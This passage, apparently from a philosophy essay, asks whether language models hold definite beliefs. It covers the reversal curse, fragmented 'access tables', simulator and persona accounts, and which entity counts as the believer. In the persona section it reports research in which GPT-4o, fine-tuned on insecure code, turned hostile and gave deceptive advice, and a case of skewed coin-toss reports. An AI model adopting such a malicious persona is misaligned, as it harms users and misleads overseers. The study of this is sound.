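Real language models have shown Jack's pattern in a more extreme form. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts about invented people. Some facts always appeared with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They then tested the model in both directions. For facts it had learned description first, the model gave the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions but the correct description for only 0.1% of names. For facts it had learned name first, it gave the correct description for 50% of names and the correct name for 0% of descriptions.

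Unlike Jack, who at least feels that he knows the name, GPT-3 showed no preference for the right answer. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the description from a fact it had learned with the name first, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Models could easily infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact was in the conversation itself, so the failure was not a general inability to make that inference.

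Berglund and colleagues found a milder asymmetry in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given a parent it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

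In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with open and multiple-choice questions, varying the query format as well as the direction. These are the results for one of their models, LLaMA2-13B-chat. Open-question scores measure how many of the right answer's words appeared in the reply, and multiple-choice scores are the percentage correct, where guessing would give 25%.

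| Query | Facts learned name first | Facts learned description first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question, name given | 95.6 | 5.7 |
| Open question, description given | 2.2 | 91.0 |
| Multiple choice, name given | 66.8 | 25.5 |
| Multiple choice, description given | 70.3 | 27.8 |

The model's knowledge of the name-first facts is much like Lucille's knowledge of the film. The model couldn't produce the name from the description, but it could often pick the name out of a list. An experimenter who asked only open questions would have concluded that the model had never learned the link from description to name.

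For description-first facts, the model could say who composed "Abyssal Melodies" without being given options, yet it did little better than chance when choosing the composer from four names. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how models recall facts. When asked to recall a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name, and for these facts a name retrieved nothing. In one case the model "recalled" that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options. An access table for the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" would have three of its four rows more or less empty.

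Later work showed that the reversal curse depends on how developers train a model. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, reduced it by training models on text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed a small model's training data and raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated why such remedies work by hiding parts of each training sentence for the model to fill in. When they never hid the first-named item, the model never practised recovering it from the second, and its accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0%. The successful training therefore seems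 to add the missing row for the reversed question rather than a general ability to reverse facts.

In stronger systems the gap is much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They made sure that each reversed question had only one right answer. Asking which film premiered at a particular festival, for example, would be unfair because many films do. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid reversal. Without time to reason, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. In multiple choice, none of the models did worse on reversed questions, and nine of the 13 did better. When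 GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap fell from nine percentage points to two.

This last result affects how to draw up an access table. Elga and Rayo count information as accessible only if the agent can use it immediately. Their example is the puzzle of finding an English word that ends in "mt". Most readers can spell "dreamt" but may take a while to think of it. In their later *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022), they argue that rationality often requires trains of thought that make a fragmented mind more unified. An access table for a language model should therefore record whether the model could reason first, since the same question may belong on different rows with and without reasoning.

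Calderon and colleagues also had to classify facts that a model gets right only in some conditions. They count a fact as "encoded" if the model can supply it in at least one of two tasks that recreate its original context, and as "known" only if the model gets all four ordinary questions about it right. They ran each question eight times and required more right answers than wrong ones. By these definitions, GPT-5 encoded about 95% of the facts but knew only about 62% without reasoning. So for roughly a third of the facts, whether GPT-5 had the information depends on whether we require success in one condition or in all of them.

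### How finely to divide the conditions

An access table with a separate row for every prompt can fit any behaviour, but it predicts nothing about prompts we haven't tried. If all prompts share one row, the table represents only a single belief and can't describe Jack. Elga and Rayo therefore want conditions fine enough to account for as many of the agent's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the table a reasonably systematic description.

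We can put rough numbers on this with Dennett's test for real patterns, which compares the length of a description with the length of the full record. Suppose the Baikal model answers 1,000 queries about which volume is larger. It favours Baikal in 95% of the 500 queries where it produces a comparison, and the Great Lakes in 95% of the 500 where it judges one. Any single belief predicts only half of the answers, so it does no better than the full record of 1,000 bits. A table with a row for each query is the full record. A table with two rows, one for producing comparisons and one for judging them, predicts 950 answers. If it takes 100 bits to describe the rows and about 286 to correct the 50 wrong predictions, the total is 386 bits, the same as for the set of beliefs in the earlier example.

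If dividing the queries further by wording gives 20 rows and raises the accuracy to 96%, marking the exceptions takes about 242 bits instead of 286, which saves 44. But the table has 18 extra rows, so the total description gets shorter only if we can describe each new row in less than 2.5 bits on average. We almost certainly can't, so the researcher should stop at two rows.

Calderon and colleagues asked each question in two wordings, one close to the source text and one more conversational, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. For these facts, it seems worth giving direction a separate row, but not wording. However, they compared overall success rates, so differences could cancel out if one wording helped with some facts and hurt with others.

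Dividing conditions by situation alone won't be enough either. Egan's Ron, a chess player borrowed from Stalnaker, plays superbly while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He uses two rows at once in a single situation, so the rows must also distinguish kinds of behaviour. A model could likewise write a correct program and describe it wrongly in the same reply.

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that no way of drawing the rows will help. His example is Magellan, a man whose beliefs about the streets of his town conflict in the way Lewis's did. A fragmentationist will say that if Magellan believes something, he will act as if it were true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But Norby says that calling a fragment active just means that it guides behaviour. The supposed law then amounts to saying that Magellan acts as if something were true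 when he is disposed to. We could make the law informative by finding out when each belief guides him. Norby thinks those findings would then be enough to predict what Magellan does, so talk of fragments would add nothing.

He is right about any table whose rows we choose after seeing the answers, but he is less convincing about one whose rows we fix in advance. A condition specifies when the model uses a piece of information, but we need the information itself to predict what the model will do. If we know only that the Baikal model is about to judge someone else's comparison, we can't predict what it will do to the pupil's essay. We also need to know that it treats the Great Lakes as larger in this condition, and that information will also help us predict its responses to quizzes, maps and arguments we have not yet tried.

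Norby has another objection that is harder to answer. A fragmentationist might claim only that someone who believes something acts as if it were true in some circumstances. But people also do this with things they merely accept. If a friend says that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat, you may call him that too, to keep the conversation going, even though you know the tooth isn't gold. Language models often do this. If a user asks for a story in which Lake Baikal is a puddle, the model will treat it as a puddle until the story ends. A row for that condition would be accurate and useful, but it would be silly to call its contents a belief.

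Elga and Rayo can avoid this result because they don't infer belief from a single row. But on an evenly divided table, the conflicting pieces of information may each predict too few typical dispositions to count as an ordinary belief, so Elga and Rayo can describe what information the divided agent uses but often can't say what it believes.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a different difficulty, which arises within a single row. Each row has a coherent probability function, so it includes all the logical consequences of what's on it. Suppose that in one condition a model can tell that A entails B and that B entails C, but can't tell that A entails C. A row that includes the first two facts must include the third, so the table wrongly predicts that the model can tell that A entails C. The paper suggests that some limits on access come from how a system processes information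 rather than from any division of it. It uses Stalnaker's example of a simple machine with two parts, each of which works out whether one of two numbers is odd or even. Until someone adds a part that combines their results, the machine can't act on whether the sum is odd. Similarly, if the Baikal model had the volume of every lake right but added up the Great Lakes wrongly, its mistake would be one of arithmetic, and an access table would describe it poorly.

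### Divided use or divided storage

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the much bolder claim that human memory really consists of separate stores, which the mind can search independently. In their view, beliefs within a store must be consistent with one another, but beliefs in different stores need not be, and people usually update one store at a time. A belief may also have copies in several stores, which makes it hard to get rid of.

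Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw much of their evidence from experiments in which the same people use conflicting information. In a 1994 study, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next corrected this. Nearly all participants remembered the correction when asked about it. Yet 90% of those who had seen it still mentioned the paint or the gas in their answers, for example by blaming burning paint for the toxic fumes. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original message and the correction, and that the question determined which belief they used.

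Elga and Rayo could put the same results in an access table, but they would draw no conclusion about how the information is stored. Their rows don't stand for parts of the mind, just as a degree of belief in decision theory doesn't stand for a number written in the brain. They compare information to a bookshop's stock, where a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the shop has a copy in its warehouse or prints one on demand. Because the table is neutral about storage, very different creatures can have the same one, which is useful for comparing people with language models.

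Bendaña and Mandelbaum think psychology should determine how finely to divide a believer, because the number of separate stores in a mind is a matter of fact. The two approaches can therefore give different counts. If training has removed the reversal curse from a model, the model answers in both directions and one row is enough. But Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that such a model still stores the two directions as separate entries. It is a further question whether evidence from inside a network should settle what the model believes.

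The approaches differ less than they seem to, however. Bendaña and Mandelbaum define a store partly by patterns of access. They see no important difference between a mind with two stores that can open only one at a time and a mind with one store that can reach only half of its contents. They also admit that they have no idea how to tell bad searching from bad organisation. If they are right, dividing a mind into stores will also depend heavily on evidence about behaviour.

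Their account of human memory also doesn't carry over easily to language models. They suggest that people file information under the place where they learned it, so that someone who learned the word "pusillanimous" in a certain café will recall it faster when reminded of the café. Language models don't learn facts in places, and the nearest equivalent is the document in which a fact appeared. The models that Calderon and colleagues tested did supply more facts when they were given the original passage. But the passage also narrows down the possible answers, so this is only weak evidence that models file facts by document.

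### Is there a right table?

In a footnote, Elga and Rayo distinguish two views of what an access table is. On the realist view, there is a single objective fact about which table represents an agent's state of mind. We might identify that table by a version of Lewis's radical interpretation, with the balance between coverage and system added to his other constraints. On the modelling view, a theorist who gives an agent a table is proposing a model and makes no claim about which table the agent really has. Others should judge the model by how fruitful it is.

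These views have very different consequences for whether there is a fact about what a model believes. If realism is right, Jack is divided but nothing about him is indeterminate, because he definitely has the information for one purpose and definitely lacks it for the other. We can't say whether he believes it until we specify the purpose. Realism about access tables is therefore a version of the view that a model with conflicting answers has several definite states, with a limit on how many we may attribute to it.

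Only the modelling view allows that there may be no fact about how many bodies of information a model has. One researcher might describe a model with two rows because she wants to predict its answers to new questions. Another might use five because he is designing a questionnaire and cares about small differences between formats. On this view neither table is wrong, and it may make no sense to ask whether the model has two bodies of information or five. The modelling view itself leaves open whether one table is the right one. Anyone who concludes that none is needs the further premise that only usefulness could make a table right. Some tables are bad on either view because they predict things that the model doesn't do.

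Ties are a problem for realists here too. If two tables balance coverage and system equally well, a realist has to either find a further fact that favours one of them, perhaps inside the network, or give up realism for that model.

A divided believer is easy to confuse with an indeterminate or ignorant one because the same mathematics can represent all three. Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented justification*, points out that philosophers use sets of probability functions both for agents whose information is fragmented and for agents who have too little information to form a precise degree of belief. An interpretationist can also use such a set to represent several interpretations that fit an agent equally well. Suppose a set contains one function that gives an event a 25% chance and another that gives it 60%. The set might describe an agent who uses 25% for some purposes and 60% for others, an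 agent whose evidence is too thin to support a precise degree of belief, or an agent for whom there is no fact about which number is correct. An access table removes the ambiguity by attaching each function to a condition.

### The Baikal model

Whether the Baikal model is fragmented depends on how its answers relate to its answers to other queries. If it favours Baikal whenever it produces a comparison and the Great Lakes whenever it judges one, a table with two rows describes it well. If none of the five answers helps to predict anything else, the table is just a list, and we have no reason to call the model's beliefs fragmented.

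If the two-row table is the best one, a realist would say that the model is definitely in a divided state, with the information that Baikal holds more available for producing comparisons and the contrary information available for judging them. Under Stalnaker's rule, someone believes whatever is true according to at least one of their belief states, so we could add that the model believes both claims. Elga and Rayo's rough guide would probably not let us attribute either belief without naming the condition.

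On the modelling view, the two-row table is a good tool for predicting the model's answers, but a researcher with other purposes could reasonably choose a different table. So there may be no fact about how many bodies of information the model has about the two volumes. But every row of every sensible table includes the information that Baikal is a lake, so we can say, without naming a condition, that the model believes Baikal is a lake.

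## Simulators and personas: whose belief is it?

An access table divides up a single believer's information. Conflicting answers could also come from different believers, just as two characters in a novel can disagree about a lake without the novelist contradicting herself. Language models learn to continue text by millions of writers, so perhaps each answer shows what some character would believe rather than what the model believes. Whether the answers reflect a definite belief would then depend on whose belief we mean.

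### The simulator view

This idea spread from an online essay in 2022, when many people still worked directly with base models. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) states it more carefully. A programmer can turn a base model into a chatbot by giving it the start of a script, with a description of a helpful assistant, some sample dialogue and the user's question. The model continues the script, and the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say next. If the script described a different character, the model would play that character instead.

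Suppose a chatbot's training text ends before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, and the chatbot says that the current champions are France, who won in 2018. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken. Shanahan and colleagues deny that the chatbot literally believes it. They attribute the false belief to a character the chatbot is playing, who tries to tell the truth and believes what a well-informed person would have believed in 2018. In their view, a base model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and no "true authentic voice" apart from the parts it plays.

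Unlike an actor, who usually knows her part, a model may not be playing one definite character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it, the chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start (unless it can make private notes). When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a completely different object that fits just as well. Similarly, many characters may fit a conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues call this range of characters a superposition.

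We can write the idea as a formula, in which the sum runs over the characters c that fit the query:

P(answer | query) = Σ P(c | query) P(answer | c, query)

A change of format can therefore change the answer just by changing which characters are likely. Suppose there are only two characters. One writes reference books and says that Baikal holds more 95% of the time. The other takes quizzes, distrusts surprising statements and says that Baikal holds more 10% of the time. If an open question makes the writer 98% likely, the model will choose Baikal with probability 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 93%. If a true/false item makes the quiz-taker 98% likely, the probability drops to about 12%. The model's two answers will then usually contradict each other, even though each character is as likely to choose Baikal as before.

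The explanation also predicts that answers will differ less between formats within one conversation than across fresh ones. If both characters were equally likely at first and the model then says that Baikal holds more, the writer becomes about 90% likely, since 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90. A true/false item later in the same conversation should then usually get the answer "True", unless the new format is a strong enough cue to make the quiz-taker likely again.

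However, the formula fits any answers if every format gets its own character, just as an access table does if it has a row for every prompt. To test the explanation, we need to know how the characters behave on other topics. The quiz-taker should also reject surprising truths about rivers and mountains. If the model rejects only the statement about Baikal, attributing that answer to a quiz-taker just redescribes it.

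### Conflicts that a change of character explains poorly

The format of a request can affect which character a model plays, or whether it plays one at all. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the words as if they were part of a data file for a programming notebook. The model was no longer writing an assistant's lines, so this was not a case of an assistant refusing or misunderstanding the request.

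Most studies of format disagreement keep those markers, though, and some of the conflicts they might find don't look like a change of character. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that this was correct. It then began its reply with "No", immediately said that the sum was correct, and apologised. Attributing these few lines to three characters, one for the reasoning, one for the "No" and one for the apology, would explain very little.

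Marks and colleagues suggest instead that the model was playing one character from contradictory stage directions. It had learned that the character is knowledgeable, but also that the character says "No" to simple yes/no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. This may be right, but it gives up the idea that each character has consistent opinions. If a character's stage directions conflict about some question, there may be no fact about what the character believes either.

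The persona account also fits the reversal curse poorly. It is hard to think of a type of person who would know a fact in only one direction and whom a model would start to play just because a question reversed it. The failure seems to come from how the network retrieves information, whichever character the model is playing.

Marks and colleagues allow for such failures by comparing the model to an author. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known the right temperature. They think that when an AI assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", the model itself probably doesn't know the right number. But this reintroduces something very like belief at the level of the model. Shanahan and colleagues likewise speak of incorrect information in a model's weights. Even if they don't call that information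 belief, they need to explain when the model can use it. An access table explains this better than a list of characters, which doesn't address it.

### How the assistant became the default

Shanahan and colleagues limited their claims to base models and said it was unclear how far the simulator view applied after further training. Nearly all the models people now talk to have had that training, and many can also look things up and take actions. Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, still warned against taking talk of belief too seriously for simple chatbots, because they can't check what they say against the world and correct it. He thought that tools such as web browsers make literal talk of belief more legitimate, and that the difference between playing the role of a believer and being one would gradually disappear.

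Marks and colleagues keep the idea that models play characters but give one character a special status. According to their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users of a chatbot are mainly talking to this character. Marks and colleagues think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to people in a story. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them believes.

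Some of the best evidence for this account comes from how models generalise. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then expressed hostility to humans and gave violent or deceptive advice in reply to unrelated questions. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear in control models trained on secure code. On the persona account, the training made the model more likely to play the sort of character who would slip flaws into someone's code, and such a character is likely to be malicious in other ways. Writing insecure code is not a sign of bad character when the user explicitly asks for it, as they might for a security course, and the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples did so.

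Marks and colleagues mention a related result that bears more directly on belief. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Apparently the training led the model to play a nineteenth-century character, including that character's factual opinions.

Other researchers have looked for personas inside the network. Its activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, called activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin explain that Chen and colleagues prompted models to show a trait, such as flattery, and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations, which is called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes the model show less.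 Wang and colleagues compared the misaligned GPT-4o with the original and found that the most important difference was along a "toxic persona" direction. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

Lu and colleagues mapped a wider range of roles. They had three open models answer a set of questions in each of 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Beckmann and Butlin report that it took 4 dimensions to account for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. In all three, the main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon, with the usual assistant at the librarian end. A long conversation about the model's own experience gradually pushed it away from the assistant end until it claimed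 to be conscious. When the experimenters stopped the activations from drifting, the claims disappeared.

Beckmann and Butlin infer that models may have only a few stable personas, as distinct from the countless roles a model can play on request. They are most confident about the assistant. The malicious character is another candidate, because training models on very different kinds of bad advice changes them in much the same way. They call a third candidate "Aura", after the supposedly conscious beings that users say they have met in chatbots. There is still little evidence that these personas are separate regions with boundaries between them. Lu and colleagues' map comes from a single study of fairly small models, and the roles might blend into one another.

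It is also unclear how much a model's factual opinions change with its persona. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that seems to mark claims as true or false, but marks them differently depending on the persona. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when models played historical figures convincingly, their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same, but emergent misalignment changed them more. A model that talks like Charles Darwin may therefore still represent the facts of modern genetics as true.

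Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a chatbot does may not come from the Assistant. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user asked for a harmless task or for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote that the coin had chosen the harmless task 88% of the time and the poisoning request 1% of the time. Its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Claude was writing the user's report of the toss, but the outcome suited the Assistant. The network may have preferences of its own, or the Assistant's preferences may affect everything the network writes.

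They also give an example in which a model's answer doesn't show which persona is speaking. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who hides what she knows, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. It would give the same denial either way, but only Alice has beliefs about those Olympics.

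### Six candidates for the believer

The individuation problem, as philosophers call it, is to decide which outputs of a language model come from the same mind. Grouping outputs by instance is only one possible answer. The table applies six answers to the invented researcher's five formats, with one fresh conversation for each format.

| Candidate | What counts as one believer | Believers behind the five Baikal answers |
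| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The trained network, wherever it runs | One |
| Hardware | A particular machine running the network | Depends on which machines handle the queries |
| Instance | The network as it runs on one conversation | Five |
| Thread | The chain of instances that carry on one conversation, even if they run different models | Five |
| Instance-persona | A part of one conversation during which one persona is active | Five, or more if a persona changes mid-answer |
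| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a network that produce one persona in every conversation | One if the same persona gives all the answers |

Chalmers rejects the view that the believer is the model or the hardware. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons, a model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent set of opinions. Hardware is concrete and does change, but one machine may handle many conversations at once. One conversation may also pass through machines in New York, Texas and California, so if machines were the believers, the user would be talking to a different one after each switch without noticing.

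An instance stays with its conversation wherever it runs. But companies sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for example when a question needs one that reasons at greater length. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, which continues through the switch because each new instance takes over the conversation from the last. Beckmann and Butlin think a switch of models brings in a new mind, for reasons that depend on how a network uses earlier text.

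### Does anything last through a conversation?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that none of these candidates gives us a lasting partner in conversation. He calls the impression that there is one the "persisting interlocutor illusion". In a passage quoted in Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), he points out that ten steps in a conversation might run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, connected only by a written record of the conversation. He compares this to a patient who sees a different doctor at each appointment. The doctors are still different people, even if each one reads a full transcript of the earlier appointments.

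Birch is mainly concerned with people who take a chatbot for a conscious friend, but his argument also applies to belief. If no believer lasts from one step to the next, a model that says Baikal holds more and later denies it hasn't changed its mind or contradicted itself, because no single believer made both statements.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that more than a transcript connects the processing of one token to the processing of later ones. As a network processes each token, it stores vectors that summarise the results of its computation so far. When it processes a later token, components called attention heads retrieve information from the relevant vectors. In Llama 3 70B, processing the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

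The links carry some information that isn't in the transcript. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before the model began the line, a representation of "rabbit" was already active, although the word appeared nowhere in the transcript. Attention carried that representation forward, and it guided the choice of words. Beckmann and Butlin compare this representation to an intention and argue that attention also sustains states that resemble beliefs.

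This is a good reply to the claim that only text connects the steps. It is weaker when a conversation moves to another machine, because companies usually don't send the stored vectors along. The new machine recomputes them by running the same model over the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin think we can describe this either as a new instance that reconstructs its predecessor's states or as one instance whose states are periodically rebuilt. The choice makes little difference to questions about belief, because states with the same content guide the later answers either way, so we can predict those answers from the same beliefs.

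A different model can't use the stored vectors, and the ones it computes may differ in content. If another model took over after "His hunger", it might plan a different rhyme and end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that an instance is a better candidate than a thread. An interpretationist might find this less convincing, since a new model that gives the same answers for the same apparent reasons is just as easy to predict as the old one.

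Keeling and Street respond to the comparison with doctors that if the second doctor had the same memories and dispositions as the first, we would have much less reason to deny that the first doctor's mental life continues in the second. Two copies of the same model are duplicates in this sense. They also think that similar models can keep a character going, as long as the replacement can represent the character's outlook and carry on in the same way. Keeling and Street therefore agree with Chalmers that a believer can survive a switch of models.

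### Personas as believers

An instance that lasts through a conversation is still a poor candidate for a believer if its opinions change completely halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two candidates based on personas. On one of these, the instance-persona view, a conversation in which the assistant gradually turns into Aura contains two minds, one after the other. They quote Chalmers, who had considered something similar, as saying that such entities would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified".

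Defenders of the instance can point to Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People said he was "no longer Gage", but we still think of him as the same man. He also kept his memories, just as Aura can draw on everything stored while the assistant was speaking. Beckmann and Butlin admit that this counts against the instance-persona view. They showed how much a persona depends on such stored material. They took a conversation in which an open model had become Aura and edited only the vectors stored during its own earlier replies. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one always called itself a language model.

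The model-persona view counts all appearances of a persona in a given model as one mind. Suppose a user grows attached to a persona called Aura, loses her account, and gets the same model to adopt the persona again. Beckmann and Butlin think it would be natural to say that the user has to some extent recovered the Aura she knew. The difficulty is that nothing said in one conversation carries over to another. One user might convince Aura that an event happened while another convinces her that it didn't, and the same mind would then believe both.

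Beckmann and Butlin reply that this mind has branches, whose beliefs can differ from each other as a person's can differ from those of her earlier self. In both cases, different experiences explain the different beliefs. This answer is reasonable when users supply conflicting information but, like the appeal to instances, it doesn't explain conflicts that come only from the query format.

Each persona view can remove a contradiction only if the conflicting answers come from different personas, and for ordinary queries they probably don't. An open question and a true/false item are both normal requests to an assistant, whereas the other personas appeared only after special training or a long and unusual conversation. The two formats might still elicit slightly different roles, such as writer and quiz-taker, but Beckmann and Butlin don't count shallow roles as separate minds. If developers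 trained away every persona but the assistant, the model-persona view would leave one mind per model, and that mind would have all the conflicts.

### Do characters have minds of their own?

Keeling and Street treat the character in a chatbot conversation, rather than the network, as the believer. They hold that the character has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict what happens, which is Dennett's test for real patterns. They don't claim to have shown that interpretationism is true or that the characters are conscious.

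Their main comparison is with Dungeons and Dragons, a game in which players act out characters. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who can't stand being interrupted by bards, and Callum plays Cadenza, a devoted bard who answers every question with a treatise on the meaning of life. Callum predicts the Queen's next outburst by considering what she wants and believes, which he could never do from the activity of Roberta's neurons. So the Queen seems to have a mind by an interpretationist's standards.

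Yet Callum can predict the Queen just as well from what Roberta believes about her and from Roberta's wish to keep the game enjoyable. That explanation requires two minds instead of four. It also still works when Callum interrupts the game to complain that Roberta has broken the rules, whereas the Queen's desires then explain nothing. Keeling and Street accept that the Queen therefore has no mind of her own. This exposes their own view to an obvious objection, since a chatbot's character might likewise be a role that something else is playing.

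If there is a player, it might be the network. Keeling and Street reply that the network has no coherent psychology apart from its characters, citing evidence that models given text outside a chat format behave much like base models. If so, attributing beliefs to the network would predict less than attributing them to the character. This is plausible for the Assistant, but the coin-toss result shows that the Assistant's preferences sometimes influence what a model writes outside the Assistant's lines.

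The player might instead be the user. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck paints a face on a volleyball, names it Wilson and talks to it. Chuck invents all of Wilson's opinions. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him and that each tries to predict Wilson's behaviour without consulting the other. They would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball does could show either of them to be wrong. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot's character would refuse a request can make the request and see who was right.

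The objection works better against characters the Assistant plays on request. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not. In the first case, the Assistant is in Roberta's position. We can predict Voldemort's lines from the Assistant's beliefs about Voldemort and its own values, so we don't need a second believer. The same goes for a story in which the user wants Lake Baikal to be a puddle. Keeling and Street similarly concede that when someone has simply told a model to be a pirate, the instruction and the fact that the model predicts text may explain its pirate talk as well as any beliefs would.

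They also hold that the network contains only the potential for a character's mind until a conversation brings that mind into existence. If a character changes gradually, its mind can continue, but a prompt that suddenly overturns its values may replace it with a new one. On their view, format disagreement between fresh conversations is therefore disagreement between different, very short-lived minds. When a character's only answer is "False", there is hardly any behaviour to explain, and a rule about how the network handles true/false items may predict that answer as well as the character's beliefs would.

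### The Baikal model

On the simulator view of 2023, the Baikal model believes nothing about the two volumes and doesn't even believe that Baikal is a lake, but the characters it plays may have definite beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues suggest generating a reply many times to see whether a character is making things up or sincerely repeating what is in the weights. If it is making things up, the content will vary a lot. The Baikal model gives nearly the same answer to each query every time, so the character answering the open question seems to believe that Baikal holds more, while the one answering the true/false item seems to believe that it doesn't.

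If post-training has made the Assistant the default, the same persona probably gives all five answers. If the believer is then the model or the model-persona, there is one believer with conflicting dispositions, and anything we could say about the model's beliefs also applies to the Assistant's. If the believer is the instance, the thread or the instance-persona, there are five believers, but each starts with the same conflicting dispositions, so none has a definite belief about the volumes before it answers.

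To check whether the formats call up different characters, the researcher could continue each conversation with other surprising truths, all presented in a single format. If the instances that began with a true/false item keep rejecting these truths while those that began with an open question accept them, she would have some evidence of two characters, each with a definite belief about Baikal. If both groups respond alike, as the evidence about default personas suggests they will, a change of character doesn't explain the conflict. In either case, the characters all believe that Baikal is a lake.

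## Testing whether one belief state predicts many answers

An interpretationist will credit a candidate believer with a belief only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder tested this in September 2026. They gave nine models the same cases in many different forms and inferred a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. They then checked how well that number predicted answers they hadn't used to infer it.

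### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder used three kinds of case, each with an unknown that has two possible values. In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it reads the transcript of a game in which some players are secretly werewolves, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one of them. In the scientific cases, it reads the materials of a survey experiment, and the unknown is whether people in one condition gave a higher average response than people in the other. They used 500 cases of each kind and 16 prompts for each case. Every prompt included the full case and told the model to reason before answering.

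Three of the prompts ask how likely something is. The model answers with a number, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges of probability. The other 13 ask for a decision. One is a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve combine four levels of risk with three framings. At one level, for example, the model must decide:

- whether to screen the patient, given that it should do so if the chance of disease is at least 1/3;
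- whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- whether to screen the patient, given that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy person.

An agent that cares only about the stated payoffs would switch at the same probability in all three framings. For a bet that wins r points or loses 1, that probability is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the agent should switch at 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

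### A hidden degree of belief

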